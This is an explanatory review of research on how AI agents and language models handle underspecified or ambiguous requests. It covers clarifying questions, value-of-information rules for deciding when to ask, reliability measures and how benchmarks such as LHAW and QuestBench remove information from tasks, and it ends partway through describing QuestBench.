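# Evaluating how AI agents handle deliberately underspecified tasks

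## What is an underspecified task, and when is a question worth asking?

A task is underspecified when its instructions lack information needed to produce what the user intends. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email program. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of checking the result, and they normally try to make every instruction complete. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it. If the automated check looks for the script at one particular file path, the agent can fail despite doing what was asked. People who give agents work are rarely careful to include every detail, so some researchers leave details out on purpose, give the agent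 a way to obtain them, and watch what it does.

An agent asked to "send the report to the team" might find two drafts of the report in the user's files and three groups in the address book that the user might call the team. It could ask which draft and group the user means. It could check the sent-mail folder to see where last month's report went. It could adopt a default, meaning a value the user never gave, and send the newer draft to the largest group without telling the user. It could make the same choice but tell the user which draft and group it picked, which turns the default into a stated assumption. Or it could stop without sending the report.

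A benchmark that checks only whether the right people received the right file gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-placed question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the standard coding benchmarks, and much of the work on underspecified tasks is an attempt to distinguish lucky guesses from well-placed questions.

### What an instruction can lack

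Trinh and colleagues planted 1,131 gaps in 300 software and database tasks and sorted the gaps into three types. Information is missing when the instructions omit a value the task needs, as when a user asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. A request is ambiguous when its wording allows several reasonable readings, as with "countries in the Middle East", because people disagree about which countries belong. A request is contradictory when no result can satisfy two of its statements together, as when it asks for statistics on northern California schools and then names southern ones. Missing information made up 42% of the gaps, ambiguity 36% and contradiction 22%.

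Missing information and ambiguity are not sharply separated. "The team" could count as one term with three readings or as a request without a recipient. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) call a request ambiguous if it has several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer, and underspecified if it has no solution until the agent obtains the missing information. In practice, test designers settle the matter when they decide what counts as correct. Trinh and colleagues give every gap a single right resolution, so an agent that picks a sensible list of Middle Eastern countries still fails if its list differs from the expected one.

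*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of coding agents, uses a narrower definition, counting a task as underspecified only if the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. By that standard, the request about the report is not underspecified if the sent-mail folder shows who the team is. This definition seems more useful for agents, since they can open folders, but it makes the label depend on what the agent can access as well as on the wording.

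After studying how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks, Pu and colleagues also sorted missing information into four kinds, based on its role in the task. Several benchmarks now use these four kinds.

| Kind | What the agent does not know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary": of what, for whom, how long? |
| Constraint | A rule, limit or threshold to observe | "Book a reasonable flight": up to what price? |
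| Input | Which file, data source or system to use | "Use the latest dataset": which one, and where is it? |
| Context | Background needed to read the request correctly | "Send the report to the team": which team, by email or by chat? |

A short request can have more than one kind of gap. This one has an input gap, because it doesn't specify which of the two drafts of the report to use, as well as the context gap about the team.

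### The value of an answer

An agent that asked about every gap would be slower than doing the work by hand. Decision theory offers a way to weigh a question against a guess. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, L the loss from a wrong guess (how much worse the outcome is than after a right one), and c the cost of asking. Assume that the user's answer settles the matter. The agent should then ask when

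(1 − p) × L > c

The left side is the value of information, the average gain from knowing the answer before acting. The right side is the burden of asking, which includes the interruption and the wait for a reply. Pu and colleagues also include the loss of trust when an agent asks too many questions.

Suppose the agent is 70% sure which group the user means. Sending the report to the right group earns 10 points, sending it to the wrong group loses 20 because it lists salaries, and asking a question loses 2. Acting at once earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, while asking first earns 10 − 2 = 8. The loss L is 30 here, the difference between +10 and −20, so the answer is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 points, more than the 2 points lost by asking.

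Now suppose the report is public, the agent is 95% sure, and a copy sent to the wrong group earns nothing and harms nobody. Acting gives 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points and asking still gives 8, so the agent should send the report without asking.

The agent's confidence differs between these two cases, but the stakes would matter even if it didn't. At 90% confidence in both, the agent should ask before sending the salaries, because asking is worth 8 points and sending is worth 7. It should send the public report without asking, because sending is worth 9 points and asking is worth 8. Sending becomes the better choice above about 93% confidence for the salaries and about 80% for the report. An agent that uses the same confidence threshold for every task will therefore sometimes make the wrong choice.

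Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make this objection to confidence thresholds and turn the rule into a procedure that agents can run. The agent holds a probability for each thing the user might want; call this set of beliefs b, and let V(b) be the expected payoff of the best action under b. For a candidate question q, the agent simulates each possible answer y, revises its beliefs to b_y, and finds the best payoff again. The value of the question is

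VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where p(y) is the probability of answer y. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, and acts once no question is worth its cost. It follows from the formula that a question has no value if the same action is best whatever the user replies, however much the reply reveals. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

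The rule's weak point is that the probabilities come from the language model itself. In the salary report example, suppose the agent estimates that it is 95% likely to be right, but its guesses are right only 70% of the time. It expects 8.5 points from acting and 8 from asking, so it acts, and scores 1 point on average. The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own uncertainty, which is one reason researchers test that estimate.

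Stating an assumption reduces L. If the agent prepares the salary email, shows the chosen group, and waits briefly for the user to object, a wrong guess might lose 5 points for the correction instead of 30. At 70% confidence, this gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 points, slightly better than asking. The advantage disappears if the user does not read the note or if nobody can undo the action.

The theory is much older than language models. Dong and colleagues trace it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and to Ronald Howard, whose 1966 paper is the usual reference for the value of information. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied expected utility to software that must decide whether to interrupt its user. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability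 that the user wanted to schedule something from the words of a message, then chose whether to do nothing, ask, or open the calendar with the details filled in.

Silence, asking and acting each have one payoff if the user wants help and another if not, so the expected payoff of each is a straight-line function of the probability that the user wants help. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, and a wanted action is better than a question about it. The lines then cross to give two thresholds, one between silence and asking and one between asking and acting. Suppose, for illustration, that silence is worth 1 if the user does not want help and 0.3 if the user does, asking is worth 0.8 and 0.9, and acting is worth 0 and 1. LookOut should then stay silent below a probability of 25%, ask between 25% and 89%, and act above that. The thresholds depend on the circumstances.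 For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in other work, so the threshold for acting should be higher.

Horvitz also recommended "doing less" under uncertainty. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week and left the rest to them. The agent with the report could similarly draft the email and leave the address line empty.

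To apply any of this in a benchmark, the test's author needs to know the payoffs, and can rarely know them. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, for which a program can find the best plan exactly. To value a hidden fact, they calculate how much each plan would lose if the fact were true and if it were false, then pick the plan whose larger loss is smallest. That loss is the value of the fact. In one task, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, although the records say 11:40. For an agent that has only the records, this fact has a value of 0.353, on a scale where a plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. A similar fact, that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, has a value of zero because the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true.

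A fact can change the outcome of a task and still not be worth asking about. In their candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but a question about it has no value because the best blend stays the same. The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. The value of knowing vehicle 1's return time drops from 0.353 to 0.007 once the agent has learned every other hidden fact. A fixed list of "good questions" for a task can therefore be only approximate. The method is limited because it considers the worse of two cases and ignores how likely each is, so a far-fetched possibility can count as much as a probable one. It also doesn't cover timing, although Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found that the value of an answer changes as the work proceeds, at a pace that differs among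 the four kinds of information.

### One success in several attempts, or success every time

The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so researchers usually run each task several times. The commonest summary is pass@k, the rate at which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, introduced a stricter companion written pass^k, the rate at which all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, then

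pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

pass^k = s^k

With a 50% success rate and three attempts, the figures are 87.5% and 12.5%.

The choice between them matters a good deal for underspecified tasks. An agent that never asks and picks one of two teams at random would score 87.5% on pass@3, which looks like competence, but 12.5% on the stricter measure. Both Trinh and colleagues and Pu and colleagues report pass@3. Trinh and colleagues reduce the effect of lucky guesses by keeping only tasks that models pass at most 5% of the time when they cannot ask.

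An average over many tasks also hides whether an agent is inconsistent on each task or reliable on some and poor on others. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest also succeeds in 50% of single attempts, but it scores 50% on both measures. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, with simulated customers and employees who held back some facts until the agent asked. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and in all twenty attempts on 47.5% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 0.03%, so the model must have been dependable on a large share of the tasks and poor on others. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, was much less consistent. It succeeded at least once in twenty attempts on 89.4% of tasks but every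 time on only 10.9%. These tasks also test whether agents follow company policies and use tools correctly, so the gap reflects unreliability in general, and only part of it comes from failing to ask the right questions.

Both measures assume that each attempt starts afresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Researchers can reset a database between runs, but a user cannot unsend an email that went to the wrong team and let the agent try again. Anthropic advises using pass@k where one success is enough and the all-attempts rate where users need consistency. By that advice, most office tasks call for the all-attempts rate.

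### Noticing, getting and using

An agent's final score depends on several abilities, of which Vijayvargiya and colleagues separate three: noticing that the instructions are incomplete, getting the missing details, and using them to finish the task. Suppose one agent notices half the gaps, gets the missing details for 80% of those, and uses 90% of those details correctly. It fills 36% of the gaps. A second agent with rates of 90%, 50% and 80% also fills 36%, but the two need different improvements, because the first is weakest at noticing gaps and the second at getting the missing details.

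A test of whether an agent notices missing information has to include complete tasks as well as incomplete ones, since an agent that always asks would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic recommends that evaluations in general test both where a behavior should occur and where it should not.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied the other two abilities by removing the need to notice that details were missing. They gave agents software bugs to fix under three conditions: with the full description, with a shortened description and nobody to ask, and with the shortened description plus an instruction to consult a simulated user who had the full text. The difference in performance between the first two conditions measures the effect of the missing details, and the third shows how much of that loss an agent recovers when it has to ask.

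An agent that decides to ask still has to ask a question that gets the missing information. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, the person who knows the hidden facts answers only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing, but if it asks "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" it learns the fact that changes the plan. Tang and colleagues also score the agent's first plan separately from its last, because a rejection hints that something is missing, and an agent can recover after one even if its first questions were poor.

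An agent can fail to use even a good answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder, a programming model, would ask the simulated user which files needed changing, receive the answer, and then search the code for the same files anyway, as records of its runs show. It fixed 52% of the bugs for which it had obtained the file locations and 55% of the others. The two groups contained different bugs, so the comparison does not prove that the answers did harm.

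## What did research on search and question answering find out about clarifying questions?

Much of the method for testing agents was developed before the agents existed, in research on help forums, web search and factual question answering. From about 2018, researchers in these areas worked out how to give a request a hidden meaning, collect replies to questions about it, and score a question by how useful its answer was. They mostly studied exchanges with one short request, one question and one reply.

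### Ranking questions by their likely answers

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, collected 77,097 posts about Ubuntu, Unix and general computing from StackExchange, a network of forums where people ask for technical help. Readers there often have to ask a clarifying question before they can help. Each post came with the first question a reader asked and the reply or edit the poster made in response.

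In their opening example, someone wants help with a setting on a computer that runs Ubuntu. A reader could ask which version of Ubuntu it is, what make of wifi card the computer has, or whether it runs Ubuntu 14.10 with one particular kernel. The make of the wifi card is unlikely to help. The reply to the question about the kernel would probably be "no", which rules out very little. Rao and Daumé put this reasoning into a formula for the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

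EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a)

Here p is the post, q is a question and a is a possible answer. P is the probability that the question gets that answer, and U is the usefulness of the post once its author has added the answer. Suppose usefulness runs from 0 to 1. If the question about the version is equally likely to get an answer worth 0.8 or one worth 0.7, its value is 0.75. If the question about the kernel has a 5% chance of a "yes" worth 0.9 and a 95% chance of a "no" worth 0.1, its value is 0.14.

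The program first finds the ten posts in the collection most similar to the given one. It uses readers' questions on those posts as candidate questions and the posters' replies as possible answers. For each candidate, a neural network predicts roughly what the answer would look like. A possible answer gets more weight if it is close to that prediction and if the question that originally prompted it resembles the candidate. A second network, trained to distinguish a post's real question and answer from nine pairs taken from other posts, estimates how useful each answer would be. For each candidate, the program multiplies each answer's weight by its usefulness and adds up the results. It then ranks the questions by these totals.

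This formula leaves out the value of going ahead without an answer and the burden of asking, both of which the general rule for the value of information subtracts. Leaving them out doesn't change the order of the questions as long as all are equally burdensome to ask, but the program has no way to determine when it should ask nothing.

Rao and Daumé hired ten technical experts, who worked in pairs on 500 posts. For each post, each expert picked the best of ten candidate questions and marked any others that were also valid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.15 on the best question and 0.58 on the valid ones. Both experts picked as best the question a reader had asked for only 20% of posts. A test that accepts only one question per request will therefore reject many good ones.

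The program's top-ranked question was one of the experts' "best" choices for 27.7% of posts, compared with 25.2% for a neural network that had the same information but didn't use the formula, and 17.5% for random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the real question from the candidates, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for the formula is modest.

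### Scoring a question by the search that follows

Expert judgments are expensive, and an alternative is to score a question by its consequences. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) did this with a dataset called Qulac, which contains 198 search topics from TREC, a series of search engine evaluations. TREC's organizers had already divided each topic into "facets", the particular things a searcher might want. Someone who types "east ridge high school", for example, may want to know about its sports program. A facet plays the same role as a hidden preference in an agent test.

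Qulac stores questions and answers so that researchers can test a program without a person on hand to answer it. It has a fixed bank of 2,639 questions, most of them written by crowdworkers who had looked through search results for each topic. Other workers received a topic and one facet of it and answered the questions as if that facet were what they wanted, which produced 10,277 question-answer pairs. To score a question, the researchers add it and its stored answer to the original query, search again, and check whether the new results suit the facet.

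With the original query alone, the first result was relevant 19% of the time. This rose to 50% after one question chosen with knowledge of all the answers, which is an upper limit because a real system has to choose a question before it gets the reply. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues also trained a model to choose questions. In conversations of up to three questions, the model raised the share of relevant first results from 18% to 27%, while the worst questions lowered it to 15%. The model improved the ranking of relevant results for 45% of facets and worsened it for 19%.

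Some of the losses came from the search engine. One user wanted to know how to do the "sit and reach test" properly. The program asked, "Do you want to know how to perform this test?", the user said yes, and the results got much worse. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues suggest that the engine could not use the exchange because the question and answer shared no terms with the facet. The question was good by ordinary standards, but the score mixes two abilities, getting information and using it, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues later separated for coding agents.

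*ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) extended Qulac into ClariQ, a public competition that treated deciding whether to ask a clarifying question as a separate task. Entrants had to rate each request from 1 (no clarification needed) to 4 (clarification essential), then choose a question from the bank. Annotators gave "What is average charitable donation?" a 1 and "I'm looking for information on worm" a 4.

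*Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) tested six methods of choosing a clarifying question on new topics. On the main measure, which scores the top three search results, asking nothing scored 0.113, always asking the best question scored 0.211, and always asking the worst scored 0.010. The best of the six methods scored 0.127, achieving about 13% of the possible gain over asking nothing. On a measure based on the position of the first relevant result, all six did slightly worse than asking nothing. Aliannejadi and colleagues called the best models' performance "reasonable", but a program that never asked a question would have done about as well.

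Better search results also don't guarantee a tolerable conversation. In an example from *ConvAI3*, a user types "Zurich zoo" and the program asks whether they want the opening hours. When they say no, it asks whether they want to know how many elephants the zoo has, and this guess happens to be right. The question is relevant, but the user has to respond to one guess after another. The organizers therefore planned a second stage in which people would rate questions for naturalness as well as relevance. In the 2021 paper, annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations from two of the models and preferred the clarifying questions from the model with the better automatic scores 56% of the time. With only two models compared, this is weak support for the automatic scores.

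With a fixed question bank, researchers can score only questions that somebody has already written. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) describes a way around this limit, which is to train a language model on Qulac and ClariQ to answer clarifying questions on behalf of a user with a given facet. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used the same arrangement for agents, giving a simulated user the full description of a software bug.

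### Listing every reading

A system can also deal with ambiguity without asking anything. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) had systems find every plausible answer to a question and rewrite the question to fit each one. Its 14,042 questions came from real Google searches, and over half of those in the more carefully checked part of the data had more than one answer. "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" looks clear, but it could refer to the film's premiere on November 4, 2001 or its release in cinemas on November 16.

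Min and colleagues measured precision, the share of a system's answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that it found. On questions with several answers, their best system had a precision of 50% and a recall of 25%, often because it gave only one answer. The rewrites were harder to score, because an unchanged copy of the original question scored 47 out of 100 on a standard measure of word overlap, while the system's rewrites scored 40, even when the system had the right answers to work from. Min and colleagues introduced a measure that counts only the words added or removed, on which the copy scored 0 and the rewrites scored 19.

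The wording of a question often gives little sign that it is ambiguous. A classifier given only the question labeled 67% of questions correctly, when always choosing the more common label would have scored 60%. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates its test questions into those that are plainly incomplete, such as "Who won?", and those that only someone with the relevant knowledge would recognize as ambiguous. It excludes the plainly incomplete ones when scoring the quality of responses, because the reference clarifying questions for them amount to a general request for more detail.

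*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) returned to asking clarifying questions. Its dataset, CAmbigNQ, pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA with a multiple-choice clarifying question. For example, "Who is Catch Me If You Can based on?" is paired with "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?" A language model drafted the clarifying questions, and people revised 72% of them. For 100 ambiguous questions, three annotators compared answering a clarifying question with receiving every answer at once. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the full list in 33. The annotators were judging other people's searches, so this is weaker evidence than the reactions of searchers who are asked to clarify their own.

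The researchers scored three stages with F1, which combines precision and recall. Their models scored 61 out of 100 for detecting ambiguity, 25 for writing the options, and 41 for answering once they had the clarification. The score for writing options is low partly because the researchers compared each clarifying question with a single reference. For "Who is the current chairman of African Union commission?", the reference was "Which chairman: 4th, 3rd, or 2nd?" A model wrote "Which chairman: 2017 or 2012?" and got no credit for its options, although the fourth chairman took office in 2017 and the third in 2012.

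The reference question is strange, since a person who asks for the current chairman presumably wants the one now in office. It probably exists because AmbigQA's annotators replaced date-dependent questions with versions for up to three recent events before 2018. Some questions labeled "ambiguous" therefore need no clarification, and later studies that use the same data have the same weakness.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, covered a wider range, with about 12,000 requests in eight categories.

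| Source of the problem | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's understanding | Unfamiliar | "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast" |
| | Contradiction | Worked examples that fit two different rules |
| The wording | Lexical | "Tell me about the source of Nile" (also a board game) |
| | Semantic | "When did he land on the moon?" |
| A missing detail | Who | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" |
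| | When | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" |
| | Where | "Tell me how to reach New York" |
| | What | "Who played Thanos in Guardians of the Galaxy?" (which version?) |

The dataset also includes clear requests. Zhang and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Giving the models examples or having them reason step by step helped only slightly, and sometimes made the smaller models overconfident. The categories are still more relevant than the scores, but they suit a system that can only talk. An agent with a browser could look up an unfamiliar product instead of asking the user.

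### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

A model might recognize that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking what the user meant. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models for this on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family, and all were much less capable than the best models of 2026. Each model answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether they were ambiguous. It did both tasks with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. Another language model then checked whether each answer contained a clarifying question.

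Without the passages, nine of the ten models recognized between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, while GPT-4 recognized 15%. When answering the same questions, the models asked for clarification only 0.2% to 4.9% of the time. With the passages, average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but eight models asked for clarification even less often and the other two showed no change. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had asked most often, dropped from 4.9% to 2.4%.

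The "knowing" in the title overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. With clear and ambiguous questions weighted equally, the ten models judged between 51% and 62% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The models rarely asked for clarification, and sometimes did so when the question was clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions, a slightly higher rate than on the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers and so teaches models not to mention ambiguity, but their experiments do not test this explanation.

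People often don't ask clarifying questions either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 recorded conversations in which pairs of people built structures in a Minecraft-like world. An "architect", who could see the target structure, told a "builder" how to place the blocks. Experts had marked phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end". The researchers found only one case in which a clarifying question came soon after such a phrase. Builders usually placed the blocks first and then asked something like "like that?" They did ask beforehand when an instruction left out a property of the blocks, such as their color or orientation.

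Madge and colleagues then put language models in the builder's place. Sixteen of the marked phrases referred ambiguously to objects or positions in the world. The human builders asked about none of these, while Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five. Llama 2 13B asked about none by default, but asked about three of them when the researchers gave it an example of step-by-step reasoning. However, the prompt told the models that they must include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, so these counts show what the models can do when told to ask and are weak evidence of how often they would ask unprompted.

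Guessing carried little risk for the builders because the architect was watching and they could remove a misplaced block. One builder misread "the previous one", heard "not the one you just placed", and fixed the mistake. Guessing caused more trouble for a builder who misread "the same thing on the other side" and had to redo a lot of work.

### When a wrong guess is an action

The scores in this research count how often a system is wrong, but give no extra weight to mistakes that are hard to undo. That suits search, where someone who gets the wrong film's release date can type another query. But an agent can delete the wrong folder, and another request may not bring it back. So although a program that never asked clarifying questions did about as well as the trained ones on ClariQ, that result would not justify letting an agent guess which folder to delete.

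An agent also usually cannot cover several readings at once. AmbigQA's systems could list both release dates and let the reader choose, but an agent that sends a confidential report to all three possible teams has made a mistake whichever team the user meant.

The need for a clarifying question can also appear later in agent tasks than in search. In Qulac and ClariQ, people wrote the questions and answers before any program ran, which works because the gap is already in the request. An agent told to "send the report to the team" may learn that there are two drafts only when it opens the user's files, and a coding agent may have changed several files before it finds that two requirements conflict. A 1-to-4 rating of the original request could miss both problems. A question bank written in advance would not contain the question the agent needs to ask, because that question depends on what the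 agent found during the task.

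## How is a complete task turned into an incomplete one?

Test designers usually start with a task that has a complete instruction and an automatic check of the result, then remove information from the instruction. The check still works, and the original instruction contains exactly what the agent lacks, so a simulated user can use it to answer the agent's questions. It is difficult to find an omission that affects the result and that an agent can notice.

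Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed LHAW to turn complete tasks into incomplete ones for any benchmark whose tasks a program can run and score. They applied it to three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use tools on a range of outside services; SWE-Bench Pro, in which they repair real software; and TheAgentCompany, in which they do office work at a simulated software firm. If an agent fails a task even with full instructions, its failure after information is removed is little evidence that the missing information mattered, so they looked for tasks that agents could already do. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, each of three reference models had to complete the task at least once in three attempts. Agents seldom finished a whole task in TheAgentCompany, so for that benchmark they instead used 13 tasks on which agents passed at least half of the intermediate checkpoints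 on average.

### Choosing what to remove

In the first of LHAW's three phases, a language model splits the instruction into segments, such as a file name, a deadline or a sorting rule. It gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The best segments to remove have the highest

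priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In one task, the agent has to make a payroll spreadsheet called april-payroll.xlsx from an attendance file called april-attendance-data.csv. Getting either name wrong would ruin the result, so both have a criticality of 1. The agent might find the attendance file by listing the folder's contents, so that file's name has a guessability of 0.5 and a priority of 0.5. Nothing in the folder shows what the user wants to call the new file, so its name has a guessability of 0 and a priority of 1.

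These scores are a model's predictions and can be wrong. One variant of a payroll task omits the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. Pu and colleagues list "What calculation should I perform with the attendance and salary data?" as the expected question. But the task still requires a column headed "Total Earnings", so a sensible agent could work out the calculation without asking.

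In the second phase, the model rewrites the instruction by deleting the segment, making it vaguer or replacing it with a generic phrase. The table shows the three methods applied to a spreadsheet-formatting task, and how often Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on variants of TheAgentCompany's tasks.

| Method | Color of the header cells | Alignment of the values | Success on all variants made this way |
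|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | "skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered in their cells" | |
| Delete | No color given | "in their cells" | 29.6% |
| Blur | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" | 19.2% |
| Genericize | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" | 27.5% |

Deletion produced the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is meaningless and so hints that something is missing. Blurring leaves no such hint, and Pu and colleagues suggest that agents make confident, wrong assumptions about phrases like "the file", which would explain why blurring hurt performance most. The benchmark they released uses only deletion, so its gaps may be easier to notice than those in ordinary vague requests.

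### Labeling the variants by running agents

In the third phase, agents attempt each variant three times without being able to ask anyone for clarification. LHAW records each attempt's end state, meaning which checkpoints the agent passed and which it failed. It then gives each variant one of four labels, based on whether any attempt succeeded and whether all three ended in the same state.

| | All attempts end in the same state | Attempts end in different states |
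|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt succeeds | Benign | Divergent |
| No attempt succeeds | Outcome-critical or new task | Outcome-critical |

The "new task" label is needed because some removals leave an instruction that still seems complete. In Pu and colleagues' example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". The age range would score high on priority, since the result is wrong without it and the agent can't guess it. But nothing in the new instruction suggests an age limit, so the agent has no reason to ask about one. An agent that follows the instruction correctly returns every user, and it fails the same way every time because only users aged 18 to 34 pass the check. The formula can identify information that matters, but it doesn't account for whether anyone could tell that the information is missing.

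LHAW discards these variants. When all attempts fail in the same way, a second language model checks whether the agent's final responses complete the instruction as written. This step removed 18 of the 233 candidate variants from TheAgentCompany.

The written definitions overlap, as the table shows. Pu and colleagues define an outcome-critical variant as one on which every attempt fails, but every attempt also fails on a new task. The documentation for their code also requires the attempts to end in different states, which removes the overlap but leaves some variants without a label. For example, if three attempts fail at the same checkpoint because the agent never learns which file to open, and the second model correctly classifies the variant as not a new task, none of the four labels fits. Such cases are probably common, and anyone who reuses the method has to decide how to handle them.

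Three attempts is also a small sample. If an agent succeeds at a variant 30% of the time, all three attempts will fail with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, and the variant will look impossible without the missing information. Nine attempts would reduce that risk to 4%. Similarly, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding on all three attempts, which would make the variant look harmless. Three attempts therefore give weak support to the claim by Pu and colleagues, in a blog post about LHAW, that the method gives "explicit guarantees" about the effect of missing information.

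The labels fit the results of several models well on MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro they depended much more on the agent. With nobody to ask, five models had pass@3 rates of 8% to 14% on MCP-Atlas's 50 outcome-critical variants and 90% to 100% on its 20 benign ones. On SWE-Bench Pro's 31 outcome-critical variants, GPT-5.2 never succeeded, but Gemini 3 Pro had a pass@3 rate of 26%, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%, so "outcome-critical" there means critical for some agents.

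The models also often failed TheAgentCompany's tasks when given complete instructions. Their pass@3 rates were only 45% to 63% on the tasks used to make the outcome-critical variants, and four of the 13 original tasks had never been fully completed by any reference model. An agent that can't do the original task will fail every variant too, whatever information the designers remove.

All these models date from late 2025. A more capable agent may find or infer details that they could not, so researchers who use the variants with newer agents should rerun the third phase.

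### Success after one and two removals

The released benchmark has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, 100 from SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany. Of these, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. For MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues report each model's pass@3 rate after one removal and after two.

| Model | Complete task | One segment removed | Two segments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
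| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 38.7% |

The average success rate fell from 96% to about 51% after one removal and 39% after two. When the agents could question a simulated user, it was 71% after one removal and 73% after two.

The table shows that removals lower success rates, but it is a poor guide to how much a typical removal lowers them. Three of the models start at 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks on which those three had succeeded. They also chose the variants to fit a quota of 50% outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 20% benign, and a quota with more benign variants would have produced higher success rates. Each MCP-Atlas variant also comes from a different task, so the 38 tasks that lost one segment are not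 the 62 that lost two. The second removal appears to lower Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by about 22 points and GPT-5.2's by only 4, but some of that may come from differences between the two sets of tasks. To measure the effect of a second removal, researchers would have to remove one segment and then another from the same task.

### Proving that information is missing

An agent can fail a variant for reasons other than the missing information. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this problem by using puzzles for which a program can prove that information is missing. Each puzzle has a set of variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target to work out. A puzzle is underspecified if the rules and known values don't determine the target. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the target is the number she has now. This becomes y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1,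 and nobody can find y without x₀.

Every incomplete puzzle in QuestBench can be solved with one more fact. In some puzzles, several facts are unknown and any one of them would be enough, so more than one question can be right. The model picks a question from a list and gets credit if the answer would solve the puzzle.

QuestBench has three kinds of puzzle. The logic puzzles give rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and ask whether another claim about her is true. A program works backward from the claim and from its opposite to find a fact that would settle the question either way, then withholds that fact.

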